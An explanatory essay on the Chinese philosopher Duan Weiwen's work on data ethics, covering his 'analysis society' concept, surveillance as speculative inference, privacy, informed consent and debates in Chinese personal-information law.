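# Duan Weiwen on data ethics, big data and personal privacy

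## Who is Duan Weiwen, and what has he written about data?

Duan Weiwen (段伟文) is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state research academy in Beijing. He writes on the ethics of the internet, big data and artificial intelligence. In several articles he describes what he calls the "analysis society" (解析社会), a society whose institutions operate by analysing people's behaviour with data and algorithms, and asks what limits such analysis needs.

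### Career

Duan took his first degree in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's degree and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China. These details come from *Weiwen Duan*, a profile by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank headquartered in Los Angeles. The profile is connected with his 2020-2021 fellowship at the institute's China Center, where his subject was facial recognition. He wanted to find out what China could learn from other societies' attitudes to the technology, and he planned to lead the drafting of a comprehensive report that would also draw on China's own cultural and philosophical background.

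At the time of that profile, Duan headed the Institute of Philosophy's department of philosophy of science and technology and directed the academy's Research Center for Science, Technology and Society. He was also a deputy chairman of the Committee of Big Data Experts of China and led a philosophical project on the "intelligence revolution", supported by the national social science fund and planned for 2017 to 2022. The Berggruen Institute adds that he works closely with industry as well as academics. Duan therefore writes about surveillance as a member of a state academy who also has ties to the people who build the systems.

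Duan was still at CASS in mid-2026. Yang (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report on artificial superintelligence, lists him under the academy, apparently as one of the report's expert advisers. The list gives only affiliations, so it does not show whether he still runs the department or the research centre. The latest firm evidence that he ran either is from November 2022, when China Daily's *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022) introduced him as head of the research centre.

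### The terms he uses

One example, a payment app, is enough to explain most of the terms in Duan's writings on data. Suppose a woman buys soy milk and a bun from the same stall at about 7:50 every working day and pays by scanning a code with her phone.

Datafication turns her breakfast purchase into a record. The app stores her account, the amount, the stall and the time. If she had paid in cash, the stallholder might have remembered her face, but nobody could have searched that memory or combined it with anything else.

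Big data refers to very large and varied collections of records, such as customers' receipts, in which an organisation uses software to find patterns. Wang Shijun, writing in the journal 智能社会研究 (2024) ("Research on the Intelligent Society"), lists sensors, electronic transactions, emails, video and streams of clicks among the sources of these records. He contrasts big data with the older method of random sampling, which aimed to get the most information out of the least data. A researcher who wanted to know what a city eats for breakfast used to question perhaps a thousand residents and work out averages. A payment company can study its customers' purchases without questioning anyone. Its records leave out people who pay in cash, but they show what each customer does, including that a particular woman stopped coming to a breakfast stall in March.

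The company does not know from this why she stopped. She may have lost her job, moved, or started eating at home. The encyclopedia entry *Scientific Research and Big Data* describes data science as a combination of computational, algorithmic, statistical and mathematical techniques for "extrapolating knowledge from big data". "Extrapolating" is the right word because the payment is on record, while anything further about the customer is an inference that may be mistaken. Much of Duan's criticism of surveillance depends on this difference between what is recorded and what is inferred.

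China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, defines personal information in Article 4 as information of any kind, in electronic or other form, that relates to an identified or identifiable natural person, except anonymised information. The legal scholar Wang Liming quotes this definition in *個人信息保護法的亮點與適用* ("Highlights and Application of the Personal Information Protection Law") and points out that it is wider than the Civil Code's, which covers information that helps to identify someone. The woman's phone number meets both definitions. "Soy milk, 7:50, six yuan" would fit thousands of people and identifies none of them, but once the entry is in her account it relates to her, so the wider definition covers it without any need to show that it could help to identify her. Wang Liming attributes the change to the internet and big data, which allow information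 to affect people greatly even when it does not directly reveal a name, an address or a phone number.

The exception for anonymised information is narrower than it sounds. Zhao Wei (2024), a professor of international law, describes such information as permanently unable to identify anyone. If the payment company replaces the woman's name with a code but keeps the list matching codes to names, it has only "de-identified" her records, and they remain personal information.

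Informed consent means agreeing freely to a use of one's data, knowing what that use is. The woman consented in some sense when she installed the app and tapped "agree" under terms she probably did not read, but people have long complained that this kind of online consent lacks real understanding. Zhao explains that, under the law, a company that handles personal information should obtain the person's consent, which the person may later withdraw. The law also allows some handling without consent. He adds that Chinese legislators protect personal information as an interest rather than a full civil right, which gives the person only weak control over it.

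A stricter rule applies to sensitive personal information, which includes the information of minors. Wang Liming (2022), in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* ("Basic Problems in the Protection of Sensitive Personal Information"), summarizes the rule as requiring a specific purpose and separate consent. If the company wants the app to scan the woman's face to approve her payments, it has to ask for her consent to the scan separately from the general terms.

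Consent is also difficult because one person's data can reveal information about others. When the woman splits a restaurant bill through the app, her records also show whom she ate with. *大数据时代下新的“个人决定”与“知情同意”* ("The New 'Personal Decision' and 'Informed Consent' in the Age of Big Data"), a 2017 article by another writer, argues that because big data connects people's records, agreeing to share one's own data affects others and carries a moral responsibility.

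Privacy is distinct from personal information, although the two overlap. Wang Minda and Li Jianbiao (2022), in *隐私经济学* ("The Economics of Privacy"), use the Civil Code's definition of privacy as the peace of a person's private life and the private spaces, activities and information that the person does not want others to know. A neighbour who peers through the woman's window at breakfast invades her privacy without creating any record. A company that leaves her phone number on an open server has mishandled her personal information, even if many of her neighbours already have the number. The two categories overlap in cases such as a payment to a psychiatric clinic, which is both a private matter and personal information.

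Peng Chengxin and Yang Siyi (2020), in *论数据、信息与隐私的权利层次与体系建构* ("On the Levels of Rights in Data, Information and Privacy and the Construction of Their System"), hold that privacy and personal information have independent meanings in Chinese law and that the border between them must be judged case by case. The difference matters in practice because privacy law deals with intrusion and exposure, whereas the rules on personal information cover the handling of records from collection to deletion, including records that are not secret. A company can learn a good deal about the woman from purchases she made in full view of a queue, and a law that protected only her secrets would not cover this.

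### Writings on data

Duan was interested in how technology enters ordinary life before he began working on data. The earliest book in his Berggruen profile, *Truss up Time* (《被捆绑的时间》, 2001), is about technology and the "life world". This term comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, and means the everyday world as people live in it before any science describes it. *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* (《网络空间的伦理反思》, 2002) examined the ethics of life online before payment apps existed in China. *Acceptable Science* (《可接受的科学》, 2014) examined the foundations of contemporary science.

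Duan's work on information also includes an undated book chapter, *超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思* ("Reflections on Information Ethics beyond the Knowledge-Power Structure"). Duan starts from the basic dimensions of "information space" and asks how to think about information ethics beyond the pairing of knowledge and power. The pairing recalls Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian who argued that institutions that gather knowledge about people also gain power over them.

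"Artificial Intelligence and the Coming of the Analysis Society" (《人工智能与解析社会的来临》) appeared in the first 2019 issue of the journal 科学与社会 (Science and Society). It examines what kind of society emerges when data and algorithms can reveal how people behave. Wang Shijun, who draws on the article in 智能社会研究, reports that it compares data to the lenses that appeared in the thirteenth century. On this account, data make human behavior visible in quantities, and algorithms then find its regularities.

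The translation "analysis" loses a little of the meaning of Duan's term, 解析. As Wang Shijun explains, computer scientists use the word for the level of detail in which data captures its object, so it suggests a sharper picture as well as a study of the parts. The Chinese edition of a book by the German author Christoph Kucklick, *微粒社会* ("The Granular Society"), had already used the word in 2018 for a society that measures each person individually and no longer focuses on averages. The two ideas are similar enough that Wang Shijun uses Duan's articles to explain Kucklick's theory, but this does not show that Duan took the term from the book.

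Duan published two works on these themes in 2020. In the article "Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society" (《面向智能解析社会的伦理校准》), in the fourth issue of that year's Journal of Shanghai Jiao Tong University (Philosophy and Social Sciences), he asks what ethical correction such a society needs. In a passage that Wang Shijun quotes from it, Duan lists face recognition, smart wristbands, dashboard cameras and street surveillance, and concludes that the human effort to know the world has borne "the strange fruit" of a world that never tires of watching us. In the book *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (《信息文明的伦理基础》), from Shanghai People's Press, he asks the broader question of what ethics a civilisation built on information can rest on.

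In June 2022, Duan published a fourteen-page article in English, *Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society*, in Frontiers of Philosophy in China (Duan, 2022). Its title matches that of his 2020 Chinese article, so it is probably a translation or revision. In the abstract he asks where to set the boundaries of a technology that makes conjectures about people and then acts on them. He writes "from a phenomenological point of view", which connects the article with the concerns of his 2001 book. He also says that nobody has yet properly examined dataism. Dataism is the belief that data and their processing are the best guide to what is true and valuable. In the stronger version that Wang Shijun describes, the world consists of data, and the greatest good is to have as much data as possible, as openly as possible.

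In 2024 Duan turned to a narrower field, the ethical governance of large AI models in finance. His eighteen-page article on the subject (《走向负责任和可问责的金融大模型伦理治理》) opens the March issue of 智能社会研究. The question in its title is how to make the use of these models responsible and accountable. Payment apps are also part of finance, and an inference about a customer there can lead to a decision about a loan.

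Duan argues less in his press remarks than in his books and journal articles. China Daily printed a statement by him in a collection of quotations from "tech moguls" for the 2022 World Internet Conference. He said that data and algorithms had caused many unprecedented conflicts of value, and he called for work across disciplines to make technology a responsible and trustworthy force for good. Few people at such a conference would have disagreed, and the statement leaves out what makes his articles distinctive, especially the claim that surveillance produces guesses.

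The 2022 article is the best starting point for readers who don't know Chinese, because it explains the idea of the analysis society at length in English. Chinese presses published the four books, and the English titles used here come from the Berggruen profile. The 2024 article is in Chinese, but the journal's English table of contents lists it as "Towards Ethical Governance of A Responsible and Accountable Financial Big Model".

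## What does Duan think data can tell us about the world and about people?

Duan thinks data can show in detail what people do, but that the conclusions institutions draw about them are often conjecture. In the abstract of his 2022 article, he calls intelligent surveillance "speculative cognition" and warns that it may misread the people it observes and interfere improperly with their agency, their capacity to act for their own reasons. His comparison of data to lenses suggests that he still thinks highly of data as an instrument.

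### Patterns and explanations

Every pattern in data is a pattern in records, and somebody chose what to record. Take the breakfast stall whose customers pay by phone. If the payment company's records show a fifth fewer sales in March, the stall may have lost customers, or the customers may have gone back to cash. More payment records of the same kind might not show which happened, because both explanations fit them. The company would have to send someone to the stall, or at least have some idea of why people change how they pay.

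Zhang Qingxiong (2018), a philosopher at Fudan University, discusses this problem in *大数据时代社会科学方法论探讨* ("On the Methodology of the Social Sciences in the Age of Big Data"). He examines the claims that big data lets researchers look for correlations instead of causes, that it lets them tolerate messy data, and that it will make statisticians more important than experts in a field. Zhang accepts that these claims describe something new, but he finds the arguments for them inadequate. He thinks we do not know how to apply a correlation until a theory explains what it means.

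His opening example is a city that may have built too many homes. Researchers used to send questionnaires to developers, estate agents, and property buyers and sellers. Suppose they now look at electricity records and find ten thousand flats that use no power. These could be homes that nobody wants, or flats that parents have bought for children who will marry in a few years. The correlation between "no power" and "no resident" is the same in both cases, but the city government would be right to stop all building only in the first.

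Frické (2015), in *Big Data and Its Epistemology*, reaches a similar conclusion about science in general. He grants that big data can give scientists larger samples and cheaper tests of their theories. But he argues that theory is "needed at every turn", and that data-driven science encourages researchers to collect data passively when they should be running experiments. Although neither Frické nor Zhang is writing about Duan, their arguments help explain why an institution with excellent records of someone's behaviour may still be guessing what that behaviour means.

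Dataism leaves little room for this gap between record and meaning. Duan finds its "value rationality", roughly whether its values are reasonable, unexamined. Meanwhile, he writes, the analysis society has "quietly arrived". So institutions are already acting as if data were the best guide to truth and value, although the usefulness of data for some purposes does not establish this.

In 2020, the city of Suzhou launched a "civility code", an app that would use residents' scores to grant or deny them access to city services and public spaces. The city rolled the program back after a furious reaction online, according to China Digital Times's introduction to its translation of an essay by 情有毒钟 (2020), *Suzhou "Civility Code"*. That September, Duan published a commentary whose title calls the code "big data" on the surface and "pseudoscience" in fact (《文明码:表面“大数据”,实则“伪科学”》).

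Such a harsh word is warranted because the city can't check its score the way a bank can eventually check a prediction that a borrower will default. No later event could show that a resident's true civility was 71 when the app gave 62, because there is no quantity of civility apart from the city's formula. The city could add more data and get a more precise score without measuring anything better.

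The sociologist Sida Liu (2025), in *Against Digital Superstition*, makes a similar charge of pseudoscience against work in his own field, the sociology of law in China. He attributes its "digital superstition" to academic incentives, new technology and the state's control over data. The state's control especially affects what a pattern in the data means, because a scholar who counts released court judgments is studying both the courts and what officials release.

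### "Big data hubris" and the people missing from the data

The philosophers Bai and Guo (2025), in *Hermeneutical Injustice in Contemporary Social Science Research*, use the term "big data hubris" for the belief that big data can replace the older methods of social science. They take the term from the computational social scientist David Lazer, who described the belief as an assumption that researchers usually leave unstated. Bai and Guo credit big data with revealing correlations more effectively and making predictions more precise, but they object that researchers treat very large datasets as if they covered everyone.

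Bai and Guo cite a 2023 report according to which 37% of the world's population had never used the internet and about 400 million people in China were not online. A dataset of app users can have a billion rows and still omit all of these people, and adding more rows from the same app would not help. They say machine learning adds to the problem because its algorithms tend to treat the statistically dominant patterns as the relevant ones and handle everything else badly.

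The harm they describe is "hermeneutical injustice", a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. People suffer it when their society lacks the concepts they need to make sense of their experience. Before the concept of postnatal depression existed, for example, women who had it struggled to explain it to others and even to themselves. Social science supplies many such concepts, and governments base policies on them. A group that researchers overlook may therefore lack both the words for its situation and policies that fit it.

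People can also be misunderstood when the data includes them. Bai and Guo discuss the European Union's attempts to track and predict migration with big data. The analysis treated migrants as a risk for governments to calculate and control, and left out their motives, vulnerability and ability to cope. Bai and Guo recommend "epistemic humility", which means admitting the limits of a method and looking for other sources of knowledge. In one of their examples, researchers studying the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago brought in former gang members as experts to interpret the posts. This reduced misjudgments caused by taking them out of context.

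Duan's worry about misreading fits the Chicago case well. But he is mostly concerned with different people than Bai and Guo are. Someone without a phone is missing from the data used by the researchers whom Bai and Guo criticize, while a payment company is unlikely to misread her, because it has no record of payments by her. If the government responded by bringing everyone online, the datasets would become more representative, but it would also expose 400 million more people to the kind of surveillance that Duan describes.

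### How surveillance becomes speculative

Duan builds his argument on how an analysis society works. Its institutions record outward things such as a place, a time or an amount. But they usually want to know whether a person is honest, can repay a loan or is planning a crime, so they guess and then act on the guess.

Suppose a lender finds that customers who abandon a regular purchase are more likely to miss repayments, perhaps because some of them have lost their jobs. A woman stops buying breakfast at her usual stall in March because she has started cooking at home to save for a flat, and the lender cuts her credit limit. The lender has misread her agency by taking a choice she made as a sign that she was in financial trouble. The lower limit also interferes with her plan, and she may never learn the reason for it.

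Duan's phenomenological point of view suggests why he objects to more than the error rate. The woman's reason for skipping the stall is part of her lived experience, and the payment record contains only the outward result. A better camera or a longer purchase history would improve the lender's guess, but the lender would still be inferring her reason from her behavior.

An institution can also cause what it predicts. Zhang and Li's *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance* lists self-fulfilling prediction among the paradoxes of government by algorithm. If police expect more crime in one district and send more officers there, the officers will record more offences, partly because they are there to see them. The new records then seem to confirm the forecast. Similarly, the woman might miss a payment because the lender cut her limit, and the lender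 would count this as a success for its model.

### A screening example

Errors also matter more when an institution searches a large population for a few people. In a hypothetical example that is not Duan's, a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are real targets. It catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
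| Other people | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The system gives the right result for 99% of the population. Yet only 990 of the 10,980 people it flags, about 9%, are targets. Other people outnumber the targets by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are targets. To make half of the flags correct, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

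This supports Duan's claim that surveillance yields conjecture. An officer who sees a flag and thinks "this system is 99% accurate" will badly overestimate the chance that the person is a target. The flag is still useful, since it raises that chance from 0.1% to 9%, but it justifies little more than a closer look.

The result depends heavily on how common the targets are. If 100,000 of the million people were targets, as might be the case when a lender looks for borrowers who will default, the same system would flag 99,000 of them and 9,000 other people, so about 92% of its flags would be correct. False alarms are therefore a strong argument against mass screening for rare crimes, but a much weaker one against ordinary credit scoring.

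A second check can also help a great deal. Suppose investigators check all 10,980 people flagged in the first case, independently of the system but with the same error rates. They would keep about 980 of the targets and about 100 of the others, so about 91% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, independence is hard to achieve, because an investigator who looks at the same records, or assumes the computer is probably right, will tend to repeat its mistakes.

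### If the guesses were always right

Part of Duan's argument, about social computing, would hold even if the system made no errors. In social computing, an organisation calculates people's behaviour in order to influence it. Duan writes that, given this attempt, the value of human behaviour should be "questioned as a problem to be solved". The English is awkward. He may mean that social computing wrongly treats behaviour as an engineering problem, which would fit his warning about "engineering thinking" in the next sentence. On a more literal reading, he is asking people to consider what makes behaviour valuable before they try to change it.

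On either reading, a correct prediction does not answer the question. A lender might know which message will persuade the woman to borrow, and that she is most likely to give in at eleven at night. If it sends the message then and she takes the loan, it has used an accurate picture of her to get around her judgment. Its software still cannot determine whether she is better off with the loan.

Wen and Wang (2025) focus on this kind of harm in *Analysis and Resolution of "Data Domination" from the Perspective of Modernity*. By "data domination" they mean that people depend on data technology and let it arrange their lives, to the point where they may lose their autonomy. They connect it with dataism as an idea and with uncontrolled data power in practice. They call data domination an inevitable result of modern technological rationality, but think society can undo it by combining that rationality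 with humanism and placing institutional limits on data power.

It is hard to see how both of these can be true unless the result is inevitable only while technological rationality operates unchecked. Duan avoids this problem by writing only of "possible" abuse and "potential" challenges to human nature, which allows for legitimate uses of the same technology. But he then has to explain how to tell legitimate use from abuse.

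### Boundaries and the "ethical reflection arc"

Duan calls for boundaries against abuse and for an "ethical reflection arc" that can restrict and correct it. His abstract doesn't list the arc's parts. The phrase may be a translation of 反射弧, the Chinese term for a reflex arc, which is the nerve pathway that makes a hand pull back from a hot stove before the person has thought about it. If he has this image in mind, a society would need a way to notice harm, a channel for reporting it and somebody with the power to stop the system quickly.

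The case of the Henan depositors shows why a boundary has to cover more than accuracy. In 2022, depositors at several village banks in the province received red health codes, which restricted people's movements during the pandemic. Their deposits had no bearing on whether they were infectious, so a more accurate virus test would not have protected them.

Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024) analysed 9,328 posts about the case on the social network Weibo in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* ("Characteristics and Evolution of Perceived Algorithmic Risk in Automated Administrative Discretion"). They found that the public was highly sensitive to the risks of algorithms and felt rather negative about them, and that opinion leaders contributed most to this feeling. Such posts show that people notice when officials misuse these systems, but not how often it happens. Liang and Liu recommend setting clearer boundaries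 on algorithmic power, which here means the power officials exercise over people through software, and reducing moral hazard, the temptation for those who run a system on behalf of others to use it for their own ends.

Duan's concerns lead to different limits in different fields. In policing, where targets are rare and a mistake can cost someone their freedom, a flag should start an inquiry but never decide its outcome. A lender can check its predictions against repayments, so the more pressing questions are which data it should use and whether customers can correct wrong inferences. An employer that trains only the workers it predicts will stay may cause some of the others to leave. Even very accurate predictions would not show that this employer had treated its staff fairly.

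### Is human judgment any better?

A defender of these systems can reply that people often misread each other too, because of a loan officer's prejudices, for example, or a police officer's hunches. Data can expose such errors. If one official fines restaurants twice as much as a colleague does for the same offence, nobody may notice until someone compares the records.

Liu Xing (2022), in *行政裁量中的技术控制* ("Technological Control in Administrative Discretion"), gives some support to this reply. Liu studied digital tools that help Chinese officials make decisions, which the central government had been promoting since 2019, and credits them with making outcomes more consistent. But Liu also warns that officials may come to rely on the tools out of habit, and that the tools can erode justice in individual cases because a standard format never fits every situation. If a form had no box for power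 cuts, for example, a restaurant owner whose refrigerator failed during one would receive the same fine as an owner who never switched the refrigerator on.

The reply does succeed against anyone who thinks institutions should abandon data because data only support guesses. A loan officer's impression of an applicant is also a guess, and often a worse one. Duan does not deny this. He writes that surveillance "may" misread people, and he asks for limits and correction, which loan officers need too. Zhang Qingxiong goes further and argues that machine decisions can never replace human ones, because a database contains only the past while the future is open. But people also learn about the future only from the past, so this argument does not show that they predict it any better.

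Human prejudice and faulty automated rules still differ in scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants who come to that desk, some of whom can try another branch, while a faulty rule in a national payment app affects everyone it applies to in the same way and on the same day. The defender's example also involves watching officials, whereas Duan is worried about officials and companies watching everyone else. Records that reveal unfair fines could well be part of the correction he wants.

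In *Before Ethical Thoughts*, Xu argues that ethical critics of algorithms ask too much of machine learning, because its dependence on data, its biases and its opacity are inborn technical defects and do not come from a lack of moral concern. This is a fair defence of many engineers, but it also strengthens the case for boundaries. If the defects are inborn, good intentions will not remove them, so the people who decide where to use the system have to take them into account.

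## What does Duan say about privacy, consent and data rights?

Duan defends privacy as a right, but he focuses more on the power of those who collect data than on the choices of the people who hand it over. He set out his view of rights in a 2008 chapter, before smartphones were common in China, and returned to privacy in a talk at a forum in Hangzhou, apparently in 2021. Neither the chapter nor the published summary of the talk discusses informed consent. But his views on power have implications for consent that bring him close to several Chinese legal scholars who think the law relies too heavily on it.

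### Privacy as an information right

Duan's chapter on information ethics, which first appeared in a 2008 collection on applied ethics, concerns "information space", his term for the spaces that information technology creates, such as the internet. He argues that everyone active there has information rights, and he names six: access to information, publishing information, information privacy, intellectual property, information security and the preservation of cultural diversity.

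Duan says these rights are at least negative rights, which oblige others to leave someone alone. Positive rights oblige someone to provide something. For example, a negative right to privacy would forbid a payment company from reading a customer's messages, but would not require it to build her a tool for finding and correcting her records. Duan thinks society might raise some basic information rights, such as access to information, to positive rights.

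Duan argues that people can no longer live apart from information space, so having and using information has become a condition of their existence. He concludes that information rights should be raised to the level of natural or basic human rights. He takes the idea from environmental justice and calls it "justice for information ecology". People who live in a polluted district have a claim to clean air even though they don't own it. Similarly, a person's claims over data need not depend on owning the data or on its market price.

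This is a better basis for data rights than a claim to a share of the data's value. Wang Shijun describes a business in which the traces people leave become "data capital" only after companies collect them and engineers work on them. One woman's breakfast receipts are worth almost nothing until a company combines them with millions of others. A right to her share would bring her very little money and wouldn't let her stop the company from using the receipts.

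However, an appeal to need justifies access to information more easily than it justifies privacy. Someone who has to apply for jobs online clearly needs access. To justify privacy in the same way, Duan would have to add that people who cannot leave a space need protection inside it. That step is reasonable, but the chapter does not spell it out.

The chapter also describes information rights as the outcome of a compromise among parties that hold one another in check, including users, internet companies, regulators and states. The rights must therefore hold against both companies and governments. Duan thinks that the parties with the most knowledge and power dominate, so the compromise will probably favour them. This may be why he wants to turn information rights into human rights, which a user could not lose by bargaining badly.

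### Privacy under the "gaze of data"

The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* summarises Duan's Hangzhou talk, "People Under the Gaze of Data". He said that digital records make people measurable, but that not everyone has the right to measure them, and that most people have little idea where the data come from or how data holders use their power. He described data as a new "skin" on which every contact with a place or a person leaves a trace. Unfavourable or suspicious traces attract attention, and he called them "data scars" because nobody can remove them.

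Suppose a man's phone records that he was outside a bar on the night of a fight. He did nothing wrong, but an insurer or an employer later treats the record as a sign of bad character.

The obvious remedy is a right to deletion, or the related "right to be forgotten", which lets people have outdated information about themselves removed from circulation. Neither appears in the summary of the talk. The image of the scar suggests how deletion can fail. If the phone company has already sold the record, or a lender has used it to lower the man's score, erasing the original leaves the copies and the score in place. But Duan's claim that the marks are permanent is too strong, because organisations can erase records and a legislature can set a date after which nobody may use them. The image instead supports a right to deletion that also covers copies of the record and conclusions drawn from it.

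Duan also thinks people worry about the wrong data. They fear that someone will expose their phone conversations or chat histories, but according to the Berggruen Institute, he says data analysis mostly uses metadata, such as the time, length and location of a call. If someone makes a short call from a cancer hospital every third Tuesday, the metadata reveals a good deal about them even if nobody listens to the calls.

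Harmless data can also support guesses about intimate matters. Wang Shijun repeats a claim from Christoph Kucklick's book that Facebook could use public "likes" alone to judge a user's sexual orientation with 88% accuracy and whether they had bought drugs with 75% accuracy. As with the screening system, the value of such figures depends on how common the trait is. If one user in ten has bought drugs, a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. A mediocre guess can still hurt someone if an employer believes it.

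In the talk, Duan gave the example that if more men than women watch Argentinian football matches, a system will probably label anyone who watches them as male. If 70 of every 100 viewers are men, the system mislabels the other 30, but it reveals no secret about them because the label is false. A privacy right that covers only true information gives these 30 viewers no grounds for complaint. They need a right to correct the label, or at least to know about it. Either would be a positive right, which Duan in 2008 was readier to grant for access than for privacy.

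In the talk he was more troubled by what organisations do with such labels. He asked whether society may use "possibility management" in every area, by which he meant using past data about people to decide their present and future opportunities. He said existing law and ethics have no answer to such questions.

### What this means for consent

Duan's remarks give reasons to doubt both conditions of informed consent, knowledge of the use and freedom to refuse it.

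Long, unread terms of service are the most familiar obstacle to customers knowing what they agree to, and companies could fix this by shortening them. Metadata and inference are harder to deal with. When a television service starts recording what its customers watch, it may not yet know that watching football predicts a viewer's sex, or that an advertiser will one day pay for that prediction. Even a customer who reads all the terms cannot learn about a use that nobody has thought of. If the service asks for consent again each time it finds a new use, the customer will soon be tapping "agree" without reading, as with long terms.

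Duan's most useful idea about freedom is the "market spiral", described in his 2008 chapter. He cites Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value to each member grows with the number of other members, so its total value grows roughly with the square of its size. Ten users can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. The disadvantage of staying out grows too. Refusing a payment app's terms is a minor inconvenience when three shops accept it, but once the landlord, the clinic and all one's friends use it, people will accept almost any terms.

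The chapter adds that the designers of online entertainment tempt people by directly targeting human weaknesses, and that people absorbed in it are less likely to ask whether those who run it hold their power legitimately. Both passages give reason to doubt that tapping "agree" is a free choice, though Duan was not writing about consent in either.

Peter Hershock of the East-West Center, a research institution in Honolulu, made a related point at the Hangzhou forum. According to the Berggruen Institute, he said that people have "exit rights" from tools, which they can decline to use, but not from technologies, which are environments they take part in. A man who refuses to own a smartphone still lives in a city whose banks and police make decisions with other people's phone data.

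Duan is still best read as wanting to supplement consent rather than abandon it. The 2008 chapter calls for ordinary people to check the power of institutions in the name of autonomy and justice, and it equates empowerment with more freedom to choose and act. An author with these commitments is unlikely to treat people's choices as irrelevant. Consent works tolerably when the use is clear and people can easily refuse, as when an app offers to scan a customer's face but also accepts a password, but it works badly as a general licence for whatever the company may later infer.

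In the talk, Duan looked for a society-wide supplement to individual consent. Driver-assistance and self-driving cars have to record the road and the inside of the vehicle continuously, and he said that current laws and ethics were far from ready for this. He argued that if future society is certain to be one of surveillance, it will need "a new social contract" to balance technological progress against risk. A social contract is also a form of consent, but people give it together and can insist on terms that no single car buyer could negotiate. By contrast, Xu Ke, a law professor who spoke the same day, listed individual informed consent first among the legal responses to profiling.

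Duan does not say who would negotiate this contract. The 2008 chapter offers a small-scale model, in which an online community starts with some shared rules, meets a conflict the rules don't cover, discusses it and agrees on new rules. He adds that this works only if the community has a way to deliberate and some source of ethical guidance. A hobby forum with 300 members might manage this, but the customers of a national payment company have nowhere to deliberate, and the company writes the rules.

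### When one person's consent exposes another

Another advantage of the social contract is that it can address cases where one person's consent exposes someone else, a problem raised in the 2017 article on "personal decision" and informed consent.

Refusing to let an app read his contacts does very little to protect a man whose number is in other people's phones. If 20 people have his number, he stays hidden only if all 20 refuse as well. If 30% of people agree to share their contacts, and each decides independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.7 to the power of 20, or less than one in a thousand. Even if only 10% agree, the chance is about 12%. Real friends do not decide independently, and careful people may have careful friends, so his true chances would be somewhat better.

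Duan's football example involves a less visible version of the problem. The system can label a woman male only because it has learned from other viewers' records that most people who watch these matches are men. Those viewers revealed nothing about her, and she may never have met any of them.

Duan's chapter says that people's pursuit of their own fulfilment online should not hinder the legitimate pursuits of others, either in intention or in consequence. He did not write this principle with consent in mind, but it applies here. The words "in consequence" would cover a friend who shares her contacts without meaning any harm.

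The principle does little as a guide for individuals, though. On the figures above, about six of the man's 20 friends would share his number, and each could truthfully say the app would have got it anyway. It makes more sense to put the duty on the company, which could stop collecting the numbers of people who never signed up.

### Three alternatives to individual control

Chinese legal scholars had been developing alternatives to individual control for some years before Duan's talk. Gao Fuping (2018), a law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, argues in *个人信息保护* ("The Protection of Personal Information") that individual control should give way to social control. He traces individual control to Europe's concern for dignity and America's concern for liberty, and argues that both traditions neglect the social side of personal information. People use this information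 to identify themselves and form relationships, and society uses it to know who they are. He concludes that the right to have personal information protected is not an absolute right to control it, and that the law should balance the individual's interests against society's.

Credit records support this view. If a borrower who had defaulted on three loans could withdraw consent and have the record erased, the next lender would be deceived, and honest borrowers would pay higher interest rates as a result.

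Duan shares Gao's belief that information is part of a common environment. But Gao's proposal depends on who exercises the social control, and Duan is much more suspicious of those likely to have it. Duan attacked Suzhou's civility code as pseudoscience, but the city could have defended it as a balance between residents' privacy and society's interest in good behaviour. Gao's approach therefore needs some limits that officials cannot override by appealing to such a balance.

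Zhu Zhen (2022), a legal theorist at Jilin University, argues for such limits in *捍卫权利模式* ("Defending the Rights Model"). He accepts that personal information has a public side, but points out that there are many public interests, some of which support individual rights. He also distinguishes a right over one's information from a mere right to have it protected. A right to protection obliges the state to provide protection of some kind, while a right over the information means that a company owes its duty to a particular person, who can demand that it comply. Zhu thinks this power secures dignity and freedom, though he wants the statute itself to consist mainly of duties and prohibitions. Adopting this account would strengthen Duan's case for information rights, because it explains how a right can matter even when the person has little practical control over the data.

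Ding Xiaodong (2018), a law professor at Renmin University, criticises individual control on different grounds in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* ("The Predicament of Protecting Personal Information through Private Law, and a Way Out"). Chinese scholars were debating whether personal information was a matter of personality rights, property or a new right of its own. Ding argues that all sides wrongly assume a person has an exclusive right over the information. The foreign laws they cite, he says, do not recognise a right that holds against everyone, as ownership of a bicycle does. He sees the law's purpose as preventing risks and letting information flow reasonably in each context. He would treat people as consumers facing a stronger party, and have public regulators deal with the risks.

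This approach is appealing because it treats the same data differently in different settings. A patient's blood test should reach the surgeon without delay but never reach an employer, and a single rule about who owns the result would handle both cases badly. Fan Wei, a researcher at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, makes a similar case in *大数据时代个人信息保护的路径重构* ("Reconstructing the Path of Personal Information Protection in the Age of Big Data"). Fan argues that rules centred on informed consent give people no substantial protection and hold back useful work with data. Fan proposes that companies assess the risk while they use data, instead of relying on a check completed beforehand.

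Of the three proposals, Ding's is probably the closest to Duan's view, since Duan also calls for balancing technological progress with risk management. But Duan also sees a danger in thinking about risk. In his account of the "gaze of data", institutions guess at people's minds because they fear unknown risks and want to act before anything happens. A lender that cuts a customer's credit on a hunch, for example, is managing its own risk. Regulation based on risk would therefore address his concern only if regulators gave full weight to the risks to the people being observed, including the loss of opportunities they never hear about.

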